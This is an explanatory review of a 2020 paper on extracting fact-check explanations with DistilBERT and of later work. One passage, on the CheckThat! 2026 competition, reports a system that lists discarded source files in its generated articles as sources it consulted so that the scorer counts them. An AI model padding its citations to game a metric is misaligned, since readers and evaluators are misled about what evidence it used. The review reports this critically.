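# "Generating Fact Checking Explanations" (Atanasova, Simonsen, Lioma and Augenstein, 2020) and its reception

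## What did the paper try to automate, and how does its model work?

*Generating Fact Checking Explanations* is a paper on automated fact-checking by Pepa Atanasova, Jakob Grue Simonsen, Christina Lioma and Isabelle Augenstein, computer scientists at the University of Copenhagen. They trained one language model both to rate how true a political claim is and to pick out sentences that explain the rating. The paper appeared in July 2020 in the proceedings of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

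Fact-checking is slow. At PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website, a journalist takes one public statement, looks up the evidence, interviews experts and writes an article that ends in a rating. By 2020, researchers who wanted to speed this up had automated only the rating. Their systems used a claim's wording, data about the speaker, the claim's spread on social networks or, in more recent work, documents that supported or contradicted it to predict whether it was true. The systems did not write out the reasons, though a few, such as XFake, highlighted parts of the input, which left readers to guess at the argument. Atanasova and colleagues wanted written explanations that people could read, and they describe their paper as the first study of how to produce them automatically.

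They also had reason to hope that explanations would make the ratings more accurate. In *Where is your Evidence*, Alhindi, Petridis and Muresan (2018) gave several classifiers both the claims and the reasons PolitiFact's journalists wrote for their ratings. The score of one simple classifier, a logistic regression, rose from 0.25 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect. A model that could find such reasons itself might achieve some of the same gain.

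### Claims, articles and verdicts

The data came from PolitiFact through two earlier projects. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced LIAR, a dataset of 12,836 short claims, averaging about 18 words and mostly dating from 2007 to 2016. Most came from politicians, in debates, interviews, advertisements and tweets, and some came from Facebook posts. Each claim carries PolitiFact's verdict: true, mostly true, half true, barely true (which PolitiFact now calls mostly false), false, or pants on fire. The dataset has 1,050 claims rated pants on fire and between 2,063 and 2,638 for each of the other five verdicts.

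Wang's best model used the claim and facts about the speaker, such as party, job and past record with PolitiFact. It gave the right verdict for 27% of the test claims, and always choosing the most common verdict would have scored 21%, so a claim's wording and speaker are evidently weak evidence of whether it is true.

Alhindi and colleagues added the missing evidence and called the result LIAR-PLUS. Most PolitiFact articles end with a justification, a short summary under a heading such as "our ruling" in which the journalist gives the reasons for the verdict. A program copied this summary from each article, or the last five sentences if it found no such heading, and then deleted the sentence that announced the verdict, which would have given a model the answer. Atanasova and colleagues also extracted the rest of each article, which they call the ruling comments, and likewise removed sentences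 containing verdict words.

The paper's first example is a claim about offshore drilling. In June 2010, during the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, Eric Johnson, a Republican candidate for governor of Georgia, wrote on his campaign blog that "the last major oil spill from a drilling accident in America" was in 1969. Mariano (2010), in *Johnson says last major drilling spill was in 1969*, checked the claim for PolitiFact. The ruling comments cite an industry report in which the 1969 spill off Santa Barbara is the largest American well blowout, at an estimated 100,000 barrels, but two spills from 1970 are also among the world's ten largest offshore blowouts. Mariano then cites three scientists who said that a spill's impact has little to do with its volume. The justification summarizes this in four sentences. The biggest American blowout did happen in 1969, but two of the world's largest took place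 in the United States the following year, and far smaller spills have been devastating, so Johnson's choice of 1969 "makes no sense".

The paper's example gives the verdict as Half-True, but PolitiFact's verdict was False. In *Candidate* (2010), an article from the following week, Mariano rated another sentence of the same blog post half true, so the two verdicts may have got mixed up before the paper was published. The error doesn't affect the method, but it explains why the justification seems too damning for the verdict printed with it.

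The same article shows how rough the extraction was. It has no "our ruling" heading, and the justification in LIAR-PLUS is its last five sentences without the verdict. Just before those sentences, Mariano writes that Johnson's statement "fails the Truth-O-Meter test", a reference to PolitiFact's rating scale. That sentence contains no verdict word, so under the rules as described it probably stayed in the ruling comments, where it is a strong hint of the verdict. Alhindi and colleagues warn that their method produces slightly noisy text.

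Atanasova and colleagues dropped every claim whose ruling comments had fewer than three sentences, which left 10,146 claims for training, 1,278 for validation (comparing settings during development) and 1,255 for the final test. The ruling comments average 39 sentences (904 words), and the justifications average four sentences (89 words). Producing an explanation therefore means cutting an article to about a tenth of its length while keeping the part that accounts for the verdict.

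### Scoring verdicts and explanations

For verdicts the authors use macro F1. Take one verdict, say "false". Precision is the share of the model's "false" answers that are right, and recall is the share of all the claims rated false that the model catches. The F1 score combines them as

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which is low if either one is low. Macro F1 is usually the plain average of the F1 scores for all six verdicts, so the rare "pants on fire" counts as much as any other.

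Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found researchers using a second formula under the same name. It averages precision and recall over all the labels before combining them, and its result is never lower and in extreme cases up to 50 points higher out of 100. Atanasova and colleagues do not say which formula they used. In Opitz and Burst's simulations with evenly spread labels, the two formulas differed by no more than a point or two, but the gain Atanasova and colleagues report from joint training is only one point.

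Explanations need a different score because there is no list of right answers for them. Atanasova et al. use ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences that a text shares with a reference text written by a human, here the journalist's justification. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. The paper reports each as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, multiplied by 100. For ROUGE-2, precision is the share of the explanation's word pairs that also occur in the justification, and recall is the share of the justification's word pairs that also occur in the explanation.

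Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, compares two candidate sentences with the reference "police killed the gunman", which has three pairs of adjacent words. The candidate "police kill the gunman" shares one of them, "the gunman", so its ROUGE-2 score is one third. The candidate "the gunman kill police" shares the same pair and gets the same score, although it means the opposite. ROUGE-L does distinguish them, scoring the first 0.75 and the second 0.5. But no version of ROUGE measures whether an explanation is correct or would help anyone understand a verdict.

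### Making training targets

A model that selects sentences has to learn from examples of good selections, but PolitiFact's journalists never marked any. Atanasova and colleagues created these examples with a method from text summarisation. *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders* (Liu and Lapata, 2019) distinguishes extractive summaries, which copy a document's most important sentences, from abstractive ones, which may contain new words and phrases. To train an extractive summariser, Liu and Lapata used a program to search each document for the set of sentences with the highest ROUGE-2 score against a human summary.

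Atanasova and colleagues do the same with the ruling comments and the justification, and stop at four sentences because that is the average length of a justification. The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best available sentence at each step instead of trying every combination. An article of 39 sentences has 82,251 possible sets of four. The four selected sentences, called oracle sentences, count as "yes" during training, and every other sentence in the article counts as "no".

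One of the paper's examples is a claim that the Milwaukee County bus system has "among the highest fares in the nation", which PolitiFact rated false. According to the justification, the $2.25 cash fare is not at the top of a national comparison, fares elsewhere reach $4, and regular riders with a Smart Card pay $1.75. The oracle sentences give a decent explanation, including the $1.75 fare, the $4 fare in Nashville, and the fact that nine cities charged more than Milwaukee. One oracle sentence, however, only repeats the claim. It was selected because the justification also opens by repeating the claim, and ROUGE-2 measures only shared wording.

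Across the whole dataset, the oracle sentences score about 44 out of 100 on ROUGE-1 and 22 on ROUGE-2. Atanasova and her colleagues treat these figures as the ceiling for any method that copies sentences from the ruling comments. Journalists mostly rephrase when they summarise, so even four well-chosen sentences share few word pairs with the justification.

### From article to sentence scores and verdict

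The model is built on DistilBERT, which Sanh, Debut and colleagues describe in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (2019). They trained a small neural network to imitate a larger one, Google's BERT. DistilBERT has 66 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with 110 million for the standard BERT, and keeps 97% of BERT's performance on a common set of language tests. It turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context, but it does not generate text. Atanasova and colleagues take the trained model and adjust it to their own tasks.

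The input is the claim followed by the ruling comments. DistilBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, too few for an average article, so the authors split the text into 300-token windows, each overlapping the previous one by 60 tokens. They average the vectors where two windows overlap. They use at most 1,200 tokens of input, which takes five windows, and discard the rest.

Following Liu and Lapata, Atanasova and colleagues insert a special marker before every sentence and use the marker's vector to represent the sentence. A small layer of 100 units processes these vectors and gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1. Training uses the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the scores move away from the yes-or-no targets. For an oracle sentence, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. For a new claim, the model returns the four sentences with the highest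 scores. Atanasova and colleagues also tried a layer that let the sentence vectors influence one another, like the extra layers in Liu and Lapata's summariser, but found no benefit.

The separate explanation model, which the paper calls Explain-Extractive, does only this. Atanasova et al. also trained a separate verdict model. It has the same foundation, but its final layer gives the six verdicts probabilities that add up to 1, and its penalty depends on the probability it gives PolitiFact's verdict.

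### Joining the two tasks

The joint model produces both explanations, which the paper calls Explain-MT, and verdicts, which it calls MT-Veracity (MT stands for "multi-task"). Both tasks use the same DistilBERT, so each affects the vectors that the other receives. A cross-stitch layer on top of DistilBERT controls how much the tasks share from there on.

Misra, Shrivastava and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-stitch Networks for Multi-task Learning*, invented the device for image recognition. Designers of networks for two tasks had to decide by trial and error which layers the tasks should share, and the best answer changed from one pair of tasks to the next. A cross-stitch layer leaves the decision to training. Write $h_E$ for the vector that the explanation task has computed at some point in the network and $h_F$ for the verdict task's vector. The layer replaces them with two mixtures:

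$$\tilde{h}_E = \alpha_{EE}\,h_E + \alpha_{EF}\,h_F$$

$$\tilde{h}_F = \alpha_{FE}\,h_E + \alpha_{FF}\,h_F$$

Training adjusts the four α values along with the rest of the network. The layer passes nothing between the tasks if $\alpha_{EF}$ and $\alpha_{FE}$ are zero, and shares more as they increase.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. Let $h_E = (2, 0)$ and $h_F = (1, 4)$, with $\alpha_{EE} = 0.9$, $\alpha_{EF} = 0.1$, $\alpha_{FE} = 0.3$ and $\alpha_{FF} = 0.7$. The explanation task goes on with

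$$0.9 \times (2, 0) + 0.1 \times (1, 4) = (1.9,\ 0.4)$$

and the verdict task with

$$0.3 \times (2, 0) + 0.7 \times (1, 4) = (1.3,\ 2.8).$$

The explanation vector has hardly changed. The verdict vector has taken in a good deal from the explanation side.

The version in the joint model is a little more elaborate and comes from Ruder, Bingel and colleagues (2017), in *Latent Multi-task Architecture Learning*, a paper that Augenstein co-wrote. It splits each task's layer into two subspaces, one for information that only this task needs and one for information that both can use. The α values mix across subspaces as well as tasks. A second set of learned weights, β, then merges the two mixed subspaces of each task into a single vector:

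$$\tilde{h}_P = \beta_P^1\,\tilde{h}_P^1 + \beta_P^2\,\tilde{h}_P^2$$

where P is either E or F. To continue the invented example, suppose the explanation task's other subspace comes out as (0.5, 1.0) and the β values are 0.8 and 0.2. The merged vector is 0.8 × (1.9, 0.4) + 0.2 × (0.5, 1.0) = (1.62, 0.52), and the sentence scores come from that.

To check that such weights respond sensibly, Ruder and colleagues paired a real task with a copy whose labels they had randomly scrambled. The layer allows sharing but does not force it, and the network soon learned to give the scrambled copy little weight.

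Training needs a single number to minimise, so the authors add the two penalties together:

$$L = 0.9 \times L_{\text{explanation}} + 0.1 \times L_{\text{verdict}}$$

Atanasova and her colleagues chose the weights by trying different values, and report that the best results came when the weights brought the two penalties to roughly the same scale. A rough calculation shows why this takes a ratio of about nine to one. About four sentences in 39 are oracle sentences, so a model that has learned only this proportion gives every sentence a score of 0.1, and its average penalty is about 0.33 per sentence. A model that spreads its probability evenly over six verdicts has a penalty of about 1.79. Multiplying the first by 0.9 and the second by 0.1 gives 0.30 and 0.18. The 0.9 therefore keeps the verdict penalty from dominating the training, and doesn't mean that explanations mattered nine times as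 much to the authors.

### What the design implies

The model builds each explanation by selecting sentences from a journalist's finished fact check. It writes no text of its own, despite the word "generating" in the paper's title. Jolly, Atanasova and Augenstein (2021) likewise write in *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing* that the earlier method was to "select a few important sentences from a long fact checking report". For the oil-spill claim, the model could return the sentences about the 1970 spills and the three scientists, but not the conclusion that Johnson's choice of year makes no sense, because that sentence belongs to the justification, which is not part of the input.

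The model computes its verdict from vectors derived from the claim and the ruling comments, and selects the top four sentences as a separate output. Replacing those four with any others from the article would not change the verdict. An explanation from this model can therefore be plausible (convincing to a reader) without being faithful (reporting what produced the verdict). Joint training may push both tasks towards the same passages, but the loss does not penalise the model when they rely on different ones.

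A stricter design would select the sentences first and base the verdict only on them. Atanasova and colleagues cite a related 2018 experiment by Oana-Maria Camburu and others on judging whether one sentence follows from another. In that experiment, producing the explanation before the answer made the explanations better but the answers less accurate.

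## Did joint training help, and what did human readers find?

Joint training raised the verdict score by one point out of 100 and slightly lowered the explanations' ROUGE scores. Human readers still ranked the joint model's explanations a little above the separate model's for coverage and overall quality. But the samples were small, and the readers often disagreed with one another.

### Verdict scores

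Atanasova and colleagues report these macro F1 scores on the test claims:

| What the model had to go on | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Claim and facts about the speaker (Wang's 2017 model) | 0.274 |
| Claim and oracle sentences | 0.300 |
| Claim and ruling comments, separate verdict model | 0.313 |
| Claim and ruling comments, joint model | 0.323 |
| Claim and the journalist's justification | 0.443 |

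The joint model scores 0.010 higher than the separate verdict model. This gain may be real, but it could also be due to chance. If the scores were plain accuracies, the gain would amount to 12 or 13 of the 1,255 test claims. An accuracy near 32% on a test of this size has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is larger than the gain. Two training runs of the same model also usually end with slightly different scores, because the new layers start from random numbers and the examples come in random order. Atanasova and colleagues give one test score per model and report no repeated runs or significance test.

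The comparison with Wang's model is inexact because his 0.274 is an accuracy, the share of claims the model got right, but Atanasova and colleagues list it among macro F1 scores. They also mention a 2017 system by Yunfei Long and others that used detailed speaker profiles and reached a much higher accuracy, 0.415. Atanasova and colleagues preferred not to use profiles, which can bias a system for or against a party or speaker.

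The same kind of verdict model scores 0.130 higher when it reads the journalist's justification instead of the ruling comments, as the last row of the table shows. This difference indicates how much a good explanation could help. Joint training raised the score by only about a thirteenth as much. Even with the justification, the score stays below 0.5. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the dataset may be too small, or that even people may find the six verdicts hard to tell apart.

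They also conclude from the oracle sentences' score of 0.300 that these sentences leave out information that matters for the verdict. That difference is only 0.013, so the same doubt applies. Perhaps more surprisingly, four sentences did almost as well as an article about ten times as long.

### Explanation scores and the Gwen Moore example

The joint model scored lower than the separate model on explanations, with 12.90 on ROUGE-2 against 13.51. Taking the first four sentences of the ruling comments scores 6.96, and the oracle sentences, the ceiling for this kind of copying, score 22.23. The joint model covers 39% of the distance between those two figures and the separate model covers 43%, so both clearly learned something. The joint model was also about 0.6 behind on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. It trailed on both the validation and test claims, even though Atanasova and colleagues chose which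 version of a model to keep by its ROUGE-2 score on the validation claims.

Atanasova et al. had expected joint training to help here too. They hypothesise that a model also trained to predict verdicts starts to favour the sentences that matter for the verdict, which are not always those closest to the journalist's wording. Another possibility is that training a network on two tasks makes it slightly worse at this one. Either would lower the ROUGE score, but only the first should produce explanations with better content, so someone has to read the explanations to tell which is happening.

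One of the paper's examples is a 2012 claim by a congressional candidate named Sebring. He said in an ad that his opponent, Congresswoman Gwen Moore, was Wisconsin's "most absent" representative and had missed nearly 17% of House votes in the second quarter of the year. PolitiFact rated this mostly true. According to its justification, the 17% was correct, but Sebring had cherry-picked Moore's worst quarter. Over a longer period she missed a smaller share, though still the largest in the state's eight-member delegation.

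Both models selected the sentence that quotes the ad. The separate model added two sentences of context, that the median was 2.5% and that the state's delegation missed 2.53% of votes on average. Its fourth sentence is the journalist's question about whether Moore really was the "most absent" member, but it left out the answer. The joint model included the answer, that her second-quarter absences "easily put Moore at the top" of the delegation. It also selected her average for the other five quarters of the session, 3.4%, and her total for the full session, 112 votes or 6.98%. A reader can work out from this why the claim was only *mostly* true. The joint explanation is better, although 6.98% is hard to judge without the delegation's average, which it omits.

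However, the example does not support the hypothesis, which is meant to explain why the joint model's ROUGE scores are lower, but in this case they are higher. The sentences that mattered for the verdict also shared the most wording with the justification.

The paper's other example fits better. During a Senate race, Marco Rubio said that over half of more than 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted, and PolitiFact rated the claim half true. The justification in the dataset is poor. It consists of a question about how Rubio did on his numbers and a repetition of what he said. The separate model selected four sentences that mostly repeat the claim. The joint model's explanation repeated it twice but also included the fact that 699,924 trial modifications had been cancelled, "slightly more than half". This explanation was more useful, though its ROUGE scores were lower.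 Still, anyone who read only that explanation would probably conclude that Rubio was right, because it doesn't explain why the claim was rated only half true. The scores reflect the reference text as much as the models, since ROUGE favors explanations without reasons when the justification has none.

Two hand-picked examples can't show how often either pattern occurs among 1,255 claims. Atanasova and colleagues could have checked all the claims by giving a verdict model only the four sentences each system selected and seeing which set led to better verdicts. They did this with the oracle sentences but report no such scores for the models' own selections.

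### Ranking the explanations

Three annotators ranked three explanations for each of 40 randomly chosen test claims: the journalist's justification, the joint model's four sentences and the separate model's four sentences. The annotators worked separately, did not know which explanation was which, and could give two explanations the same rank. Loakman and Lin, who later repeated part of the study in *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024), add that the annotators were colleagues of the original authors, had experience with fact-checking data and were not all native speakers of English.

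Readers ranked the explanations on four criteria: coverage, non-redundancy, non-contradiction and overall quality. Coverage means that an explanation includes every point that matters for the fact check. Non-redundancy means that it contains nothing repeated or irrelevant, and non-contradiction means that nothing in it conflicts with the claim or the fact check. In the table, 1 is the best possible mean rank and 3 the worst, and the last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement.

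| Criterion | Justification | Joint model | Separate model | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1.48 | 1.68 | 1.89 | 0.26 |
| Non-redundancy | 1.48 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 0.18 |
| Non-contradiction | 1.45 | 1.48 | 1.40 | −0.1 |
| Overall quality | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.03 | 0.32 |

The joint model did better than the separate model by 0.21 on coverage and 0.13 on overall quality. The coverage lead is equivalent to its explanation ranking one place higher on about eight of 40 claims and level on the rest. The overall quality lead is equivalent to about five claims. The separate model did better by 0.04 on non-redundancy and 0.08 on non-contradiction.

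The annotators differed in ways the averages don't show. All three preferred the joint model on coverage, but the third preferred the separate model on overall quality, with a mean rank of 1.76 against 1.82. The third annotator also gave ties on at least two-thirds of the claims for coverage, since the mean ranks add up to 3.97 and the ranks for a claim without ties add up to 6. On non-contradiction, the second annotator ranked the journalists' justifications well below both models' explanations, which is why the justifications rank below the separate model's explanations on average.

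Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among annotators with the disagreement that would arise if they handed out the same ranks at random:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Perfect agreement gives 1, random ranking gives about 0, and a negative value means the annotators disagreed more than chance would predict. Ranks of 1 and 3 count as a larger disagreement than ranks of 1 and 2. The 0.32 for overall quality therefore means the annotators disagreed about two-thirds as much as they would have at random. Atanasova and colleagues cite 0.67 to 0.8 as the range usually considered significant, though they note that this varies a lot between fields. None of their four values is close to that range, and the value for non-contradiction is so low that the ranking on that criterion is best ignored.

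They offer several reasons for the low agreement. With only three ranks, a difference of one rank lowers alpha, and some annotators tend to give ties. The task might also be "already too difficult for humans", which they consider a finding in itself. They add that earlier studies of machine summaries and question answering, including Liu and Lapata's, did not report agreement among their human judges. They deserve credit for publishing such unflattering figures, but the low agreement is still a problem for their study.

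Annotators who often disagree on single claims can still produce a reliable average if their errors cancel out. Loakman and Lin partly checked this as part of ReproHum, a project in which laboratories repeat human evaluations from published papers on language processing. They asked three doctoral students to rank the same explanations of the same 40 claims on coverage. The mean ranks were 1.58 for the justifications, 1.83 for the joint model and 2.03 for the separate model, so the order was the same as in the original study and the joint model's lead was almost identical. All three annotators again preferred the joint model to the separate one, though one did so by only 0.03, and another ranked it above the journalists' justifications. Alpha was 0.35. Loakman and Lin also recalculated the original alpha from the raw data for these 40 claims and got 0.27, close to the published 0.26.

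The consistent result across all six annotators is decent evidence that people find better coverage in the joint model's explanations of these 40 claims. It is weaker evidence about joint training in general, because Loakman and Lin reused the original outputs instead of retraining the models. They also repeated only one of the four criteria. A second repeat may give a different result. ReproHum plans for two laboratories to repeat each experiment, and Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, describe contradictory results from such pairs as a recurring theme.

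### Guessing the verdict from the explanation

In the second human study in the 2020 paper, annotators read a claim with one of the three explanations and had to work out the verdict, first as true or false and then on PolitiFact's six-point scale. They could also answer that the explanation gave too little information. Two annotators judged each explanation. The table gives the results for the true-or-false question.

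| Outcome | Justification | Joint model | Separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gave the correct label | 40.3% | 30.0% | 23.7% |
| Both gave the wrong label | 6.4% | 8.8% | 11.3% |
| Both found too little information | 6.5% | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| The two disagreed | 46.8% | 42.5% | 40.0% |

Atanasova and colleagues take this as support for the first study, since the joint model again comes between the journalists and the separate model. They print only percentages, but each annotator judged 80 explanations, and the figures for the two models fit whole numbers out of 80: both annotators were right about 24 joint explanations and 19 separate ones. (The figures for the justifications fit 77 rather than 80.)

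A gap of five is weak evidence. If the two sets of 80 are independent samples, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7 points in the separate model's favour to 20 points in the joint model's favour. Perhaps both models were given the same claims, which would allow a sharper comparison. In the best case for the joint model, its explanations then succeeded wherever the separate model's did and on five more claims. Even so, chance alone would produce a five-to-nil split, in one direction or the other, one time in 16. The most one can say for the result is that its direction agrees with the coverage rankings.

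Annotators agreed least about the justifications, which professional journalists had written to explain the verdict. Fleiss' kappa, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.269 for the justifications, 0.345 for the joint model and 0.399 for the separate model. Atanasova and colleagues call this surprising but do not explain it.

Agreement was highest for the separate model's explanations partly because annotators could also agree that an explanation was no use, as they did for a quarter of these. High agreement in this study is therefore not a sign of a good explanation. Excluding the explanations both annotators found useless reverses the order. Both chose the same true-or-false label for 47% of the justifications, 39% of the joint explanations and 35% of the separate ones. Those shared labels were correct for 31 of 36 justifications, 24 of 31 joint explanations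 and 19 of 28 separate ones.

The question may have caused some of the disagreement. PolitiFact rates many claims half true, and a reader who must choose between true and false has no good answer for those. A careful justification for a half-true rating gives both sides, so one reader may lean towards true and another towards false. Atanasova and colleagues do not explain how they sorted "half true" into the two labels.

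When the annotators could choose from all six verdicts, both picked the correct one for only 20.8% of the justifications, 16.3% of the joint explanations and 13.8% of the separate ones. That is 13 of 80 explanations for the joint model and 11 of 80 for the separate one. The annotators disagreed about 67.5% of the justifications, 57.5% of the joint explanations and 51.3% of the separate ones.

These results support the suspicion that people also find the six verdicts hard. If two readers make their mistakes independently and are both right 20.8% of the time, each is right about 46% of the time, or less if they tend to succeed on the same claims. The verdict model scored 0.443 when it read justifications. That score uses a different measure and a much larger set of claims, but the similarity suggests that much of the difficulty lies in PolitiFact's scale and not only in the model.

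Neither study measured whether readers trusted an explanation or whether it changed what they believed about the claim. The annotators were labelling data and had no stake in the answer. They also could not judge whether an explanation reflected what the model based its verdict on. In the ranking study they saw one verdict per claim for all three explanations, and in the guessing study they saw none, so they never compared the joint model's explanation with the joint model's verdict. The explanation's four sentences could lead every reader to answer "false" on a claim the model had classified as mostly true, and the explanation would still count as a success.

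## What did later researchers criticise, keep and replace?

Most later work kept the 2020 paper's central idea that explaining a verdict is a kind of summarising. Researchers changed the model's input, how it produces explanations, and whether it also predicts the verdict.

### The model needs a finished fact check

Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, object that the model needs a fact-checking article as input, "which is unrealistic". A journalist must first check the claim, which can take hours or days, before such an article exists. By then the claim already has a verdict and, at PolitiFact, usually a short justification, so the model automates the part of the job that takes the least work.

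Atanasova and colleagues knew about the gap and called generating explanations from web pages "an obvious next step". A model that only condenses finished articles doesn't save any of the work of checking, but it has a modest use in distributing fact checks. Russo, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2023), in *Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations*, argue that people on social media rarely click through to fact checks or read long ones, so short versions could reach more of them.

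Raw evidence is harder to work from than a PolitiFact article, partly because there is more of it. Guo and colleagues note that some sources are untrustworthy, and that a web search can return irrelevant pages and miss necessary ones. A journalist has already dealt with both problems in writing a PolitiFact article.

*JustiLM* (Zeng and Gao, 2024) writes a justification from documents it retrieves. It uses the fact-check article only as an extra signal during training, so it doesn't need one for a new claim. Trained on only a few examples, it beat the language models Flan-T5 and Llama 2, which were given examples in their prompts, and Atlas, another model that retrieves documents. Zeng and Gao claim only "promising" performance against the much larger GPT-4.

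In 2026 CheckThat!, a recurring competition in automated fact-checking, added a task of writing whole articles. Truong and Tian (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, describe the set-up. Each system receives a claim, the fact-checkers' verdict and the documents they cited, and has to write an article with citations. The organisers average four scores. Entailment measures whether the article supports what the professional article says. Citation precision and recall measure whether it cites the sources accurately and comprehensively, and evidence coverage measures how much of the supplied evidence it covers. Truong and Tian's team came third of nine on the 1,158 test claims:

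| Score | Official baseline | Truong and Tian |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.298 | 0.295 |
| Citation precision | 0.223 | 0.240 |
| Citation recall | 0.240 | 0.276 |
| Evidence coverage | 0.329 | 0.902 |
| Mean | 0.272 | 0.428 |

Evidence coverage accounts for 92% of the gain in the mean. Part of that comes from a trick that Truong and Tian openly describe as aimed at the scores. Their program discards source files that are empty or appear irrelevant before the language model receives them. It then lists them in the finished article as sources that "were consulted but could not be accessed", and the scorer counts them. Entailment, the score that most directly measures whether the article makes the right argument, did not improve. Both systems use small models (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and GPT-5-mini for the baseline), so an entailment score of 0.3 is weak evidence of what the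 strongest models of 2026 could do.

The competition also addresses only part of the objection by Guo and colleagues. The systems are no longer given a finished article, but a human has still found the sources and decided the verdict. Knowing the verdict helps the systems considerably. On 200 development claims, a prompt that made the model write towards the known verdict raised the mean score from 0.313 to 0.430, mostly through better citations.

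The task grew out of QRAFT, a 2025 system by Sahnan and others. One QRAFT agent plans the article, a second writes it and a third revises it by asking questions. QRAFT runs on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and scored higher than JustiLM on automatic measures. But Truong and Tian report that professional fact-checkers preferred human-written articles to QRAFT's.

### Copied sentences read badly

Both models' explanations of the claim about Gwen Moore's absences begin "Then he turns to the ad's main point", and neither makes clear who "he" is. This is bound to happen when a model copies sentences from an article, and the obvious remedy is to have the model write its own.

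Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, did that within months. They built PUBHEALTH, a dataset of 11,832 health claims from fact-checking sites, a site that reviews health journalism, and the news agencies AP and Reuters. Each claim has one of four verdicts (true, false, mixture or unproven) and an explanation by a journalist. One model picks the five sentences in the article most similar to the claim and predicts a verdict from them. A separate abstractive summariser, based on Liu and Lapata's, writes the explanation.

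The best verdict model on PUBHEALTH reached a macro F1 of 0.705, far above any score on LIAR-PLUS, but the scores aren't comparable. PUBHEALTH has four verdicts instead of six, and about two-thirds of its true claims are AP and Reuters headlines, which Kotonya and Toni assumed to be true. A model can therefore get many of them right by recognising the style of a news headline.

The written explanations had a new problem, because the model could make up statements instead of only picking the wrong sentences, as an extractive model can. One false claim in the dataset is that under Obamacare, patients aged 76 and over need their own doctor to admit them to hospital, or Medicare won't pay. For this claim, the summariser trained on health claims generated the statement that the law "does not require Medicare to admit patients to a hospital". Medicare is an insurance programme and doesn't admit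 patients.

Five annotators also rated explanations of 25 claims. No sentence contradicted the claim in 77% of the health-trained model's explanations, 89% of those from a version trained on other topics, and 98% of the journalists'. Kotonya and Toni made an exception for false claims, which an explanation should contradict. The health-trained model had higher ROUGE scores than the other version, so ROUGE and the human ratings again ranked the models differently, although 25 claims is a small sample.

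On LIAR-PLUS, too, extracted explanations at first scored higher than newly written ones. In *Extractive and Abstractive Explanations for Fact-Checking and Evaluation of News*, Kazemi, Li and colleagues (2021) compared GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with a method that extracts sentences that are both central to the article and similar to the claim. This method needs no training on fact checks. It scored 10.4 on ROUGE-2, and GPT-2 scored 5.8. For the claim that nearly half of Oregon's children are poor, GPT-2 wrote that about 47% were *not* poor, and then that the share of poor children was "actually closer to half". By the federal definition, 23% were poor and another 21% lived in low-income families.

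#### Editing the extracted sentences

*Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing* tries a compromise, which is to extract sentences first and then repair them. Jolly, Atanasova and Augenstein kept the 2020 joint model for the extraction, but took six sentences instead of four for LIAR-PLUS and five for PUBHEALTH. The editing needs no examples of good edits and works like this:

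1. The program picks one of three operations at random (insert, delete or reorder) and a random phrase to apply it to. For an insertion, a language model proposes a word to put before the phrase. For a reordering, the program tries several new positions and GPT-2 chooses the most fluent.
2. It scores the new text and decides whether to keep the change.
3. It repeats this for 220 steps.
4. A grammar checker corrects the result, and the program removes any sentence without a verb.
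5. Pegasus, a summarisation model, paraphrases what is left.

The score in step 2 is a product:

$$f = f_{\text{fluency}}^{1.5} \times f_{\text{meaning}} \times f_{\text{length}}^{1.4} \times f_{\text{names}}^{0.95}$$

Fluency is the probability GPT-2 gives the text. Meaning is the text's similarity to the original, both in keywords and as a whole. The length term rewards short texts, and the last term counts the names of people, places and organisations, so that deleting them lowers the score. The program accepts an insertion only if it raises the score by more than 10%, but accepts a deletion that lowers the score by up to 3% and a reordering that lowers it by up to 6%.

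All this favours cutting words. Even the fluency term does, because GPT-2 calculates a text's probability by multiplying together one number below 1 for each word, so every extra word lowers it. On LIAR-PLUS the explanations shrank from 136 tokens to 99, close to the journalists' 89. They also became easier to read, rising from 59 to 66 on the Flesch scale, where 66 is plain English for a 13- to 15-year-old.

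Two annotators per dataset then compared the extracted sentences with the edited version for 40 claims. The table gives the percentage of claims on which each annotator preferred each version. They had no preference on the rest.

| Dataset and criterion | First annotator (extracted / edited) | Second annotator (extracted / edited) |
|---|---|---|
| LIAR-PLUS, coverage | 42.5 / 0 | 40 / 5 |
| LIAR-PLUS, non-redundancy | 10 / 87.5 | 7.5 / 10 |
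| LIAR-PLUS, fluency | 40 / 57.5 | 77.5 / 15 |
| PUBHEALTH, coverage | 27.5 / 60 | 22.5 / 20 |
| PUBHEALTH, non-redundancy | 10 / 82.5 | 7.5 / 75 |
| PUBHEALTH, fluency | 35 / 52.5 | 20 / 72.5 |

Jolly, Atanasova and Augenstein conclude that editing improves fluency on both datasets. The table supports this for PUBHEALTH, but for LIAR-PLUS one annotator agreed and the other strongly preferred the unedited sentences. Both also found that editing the LIAR-PLUS sentences lost important content.

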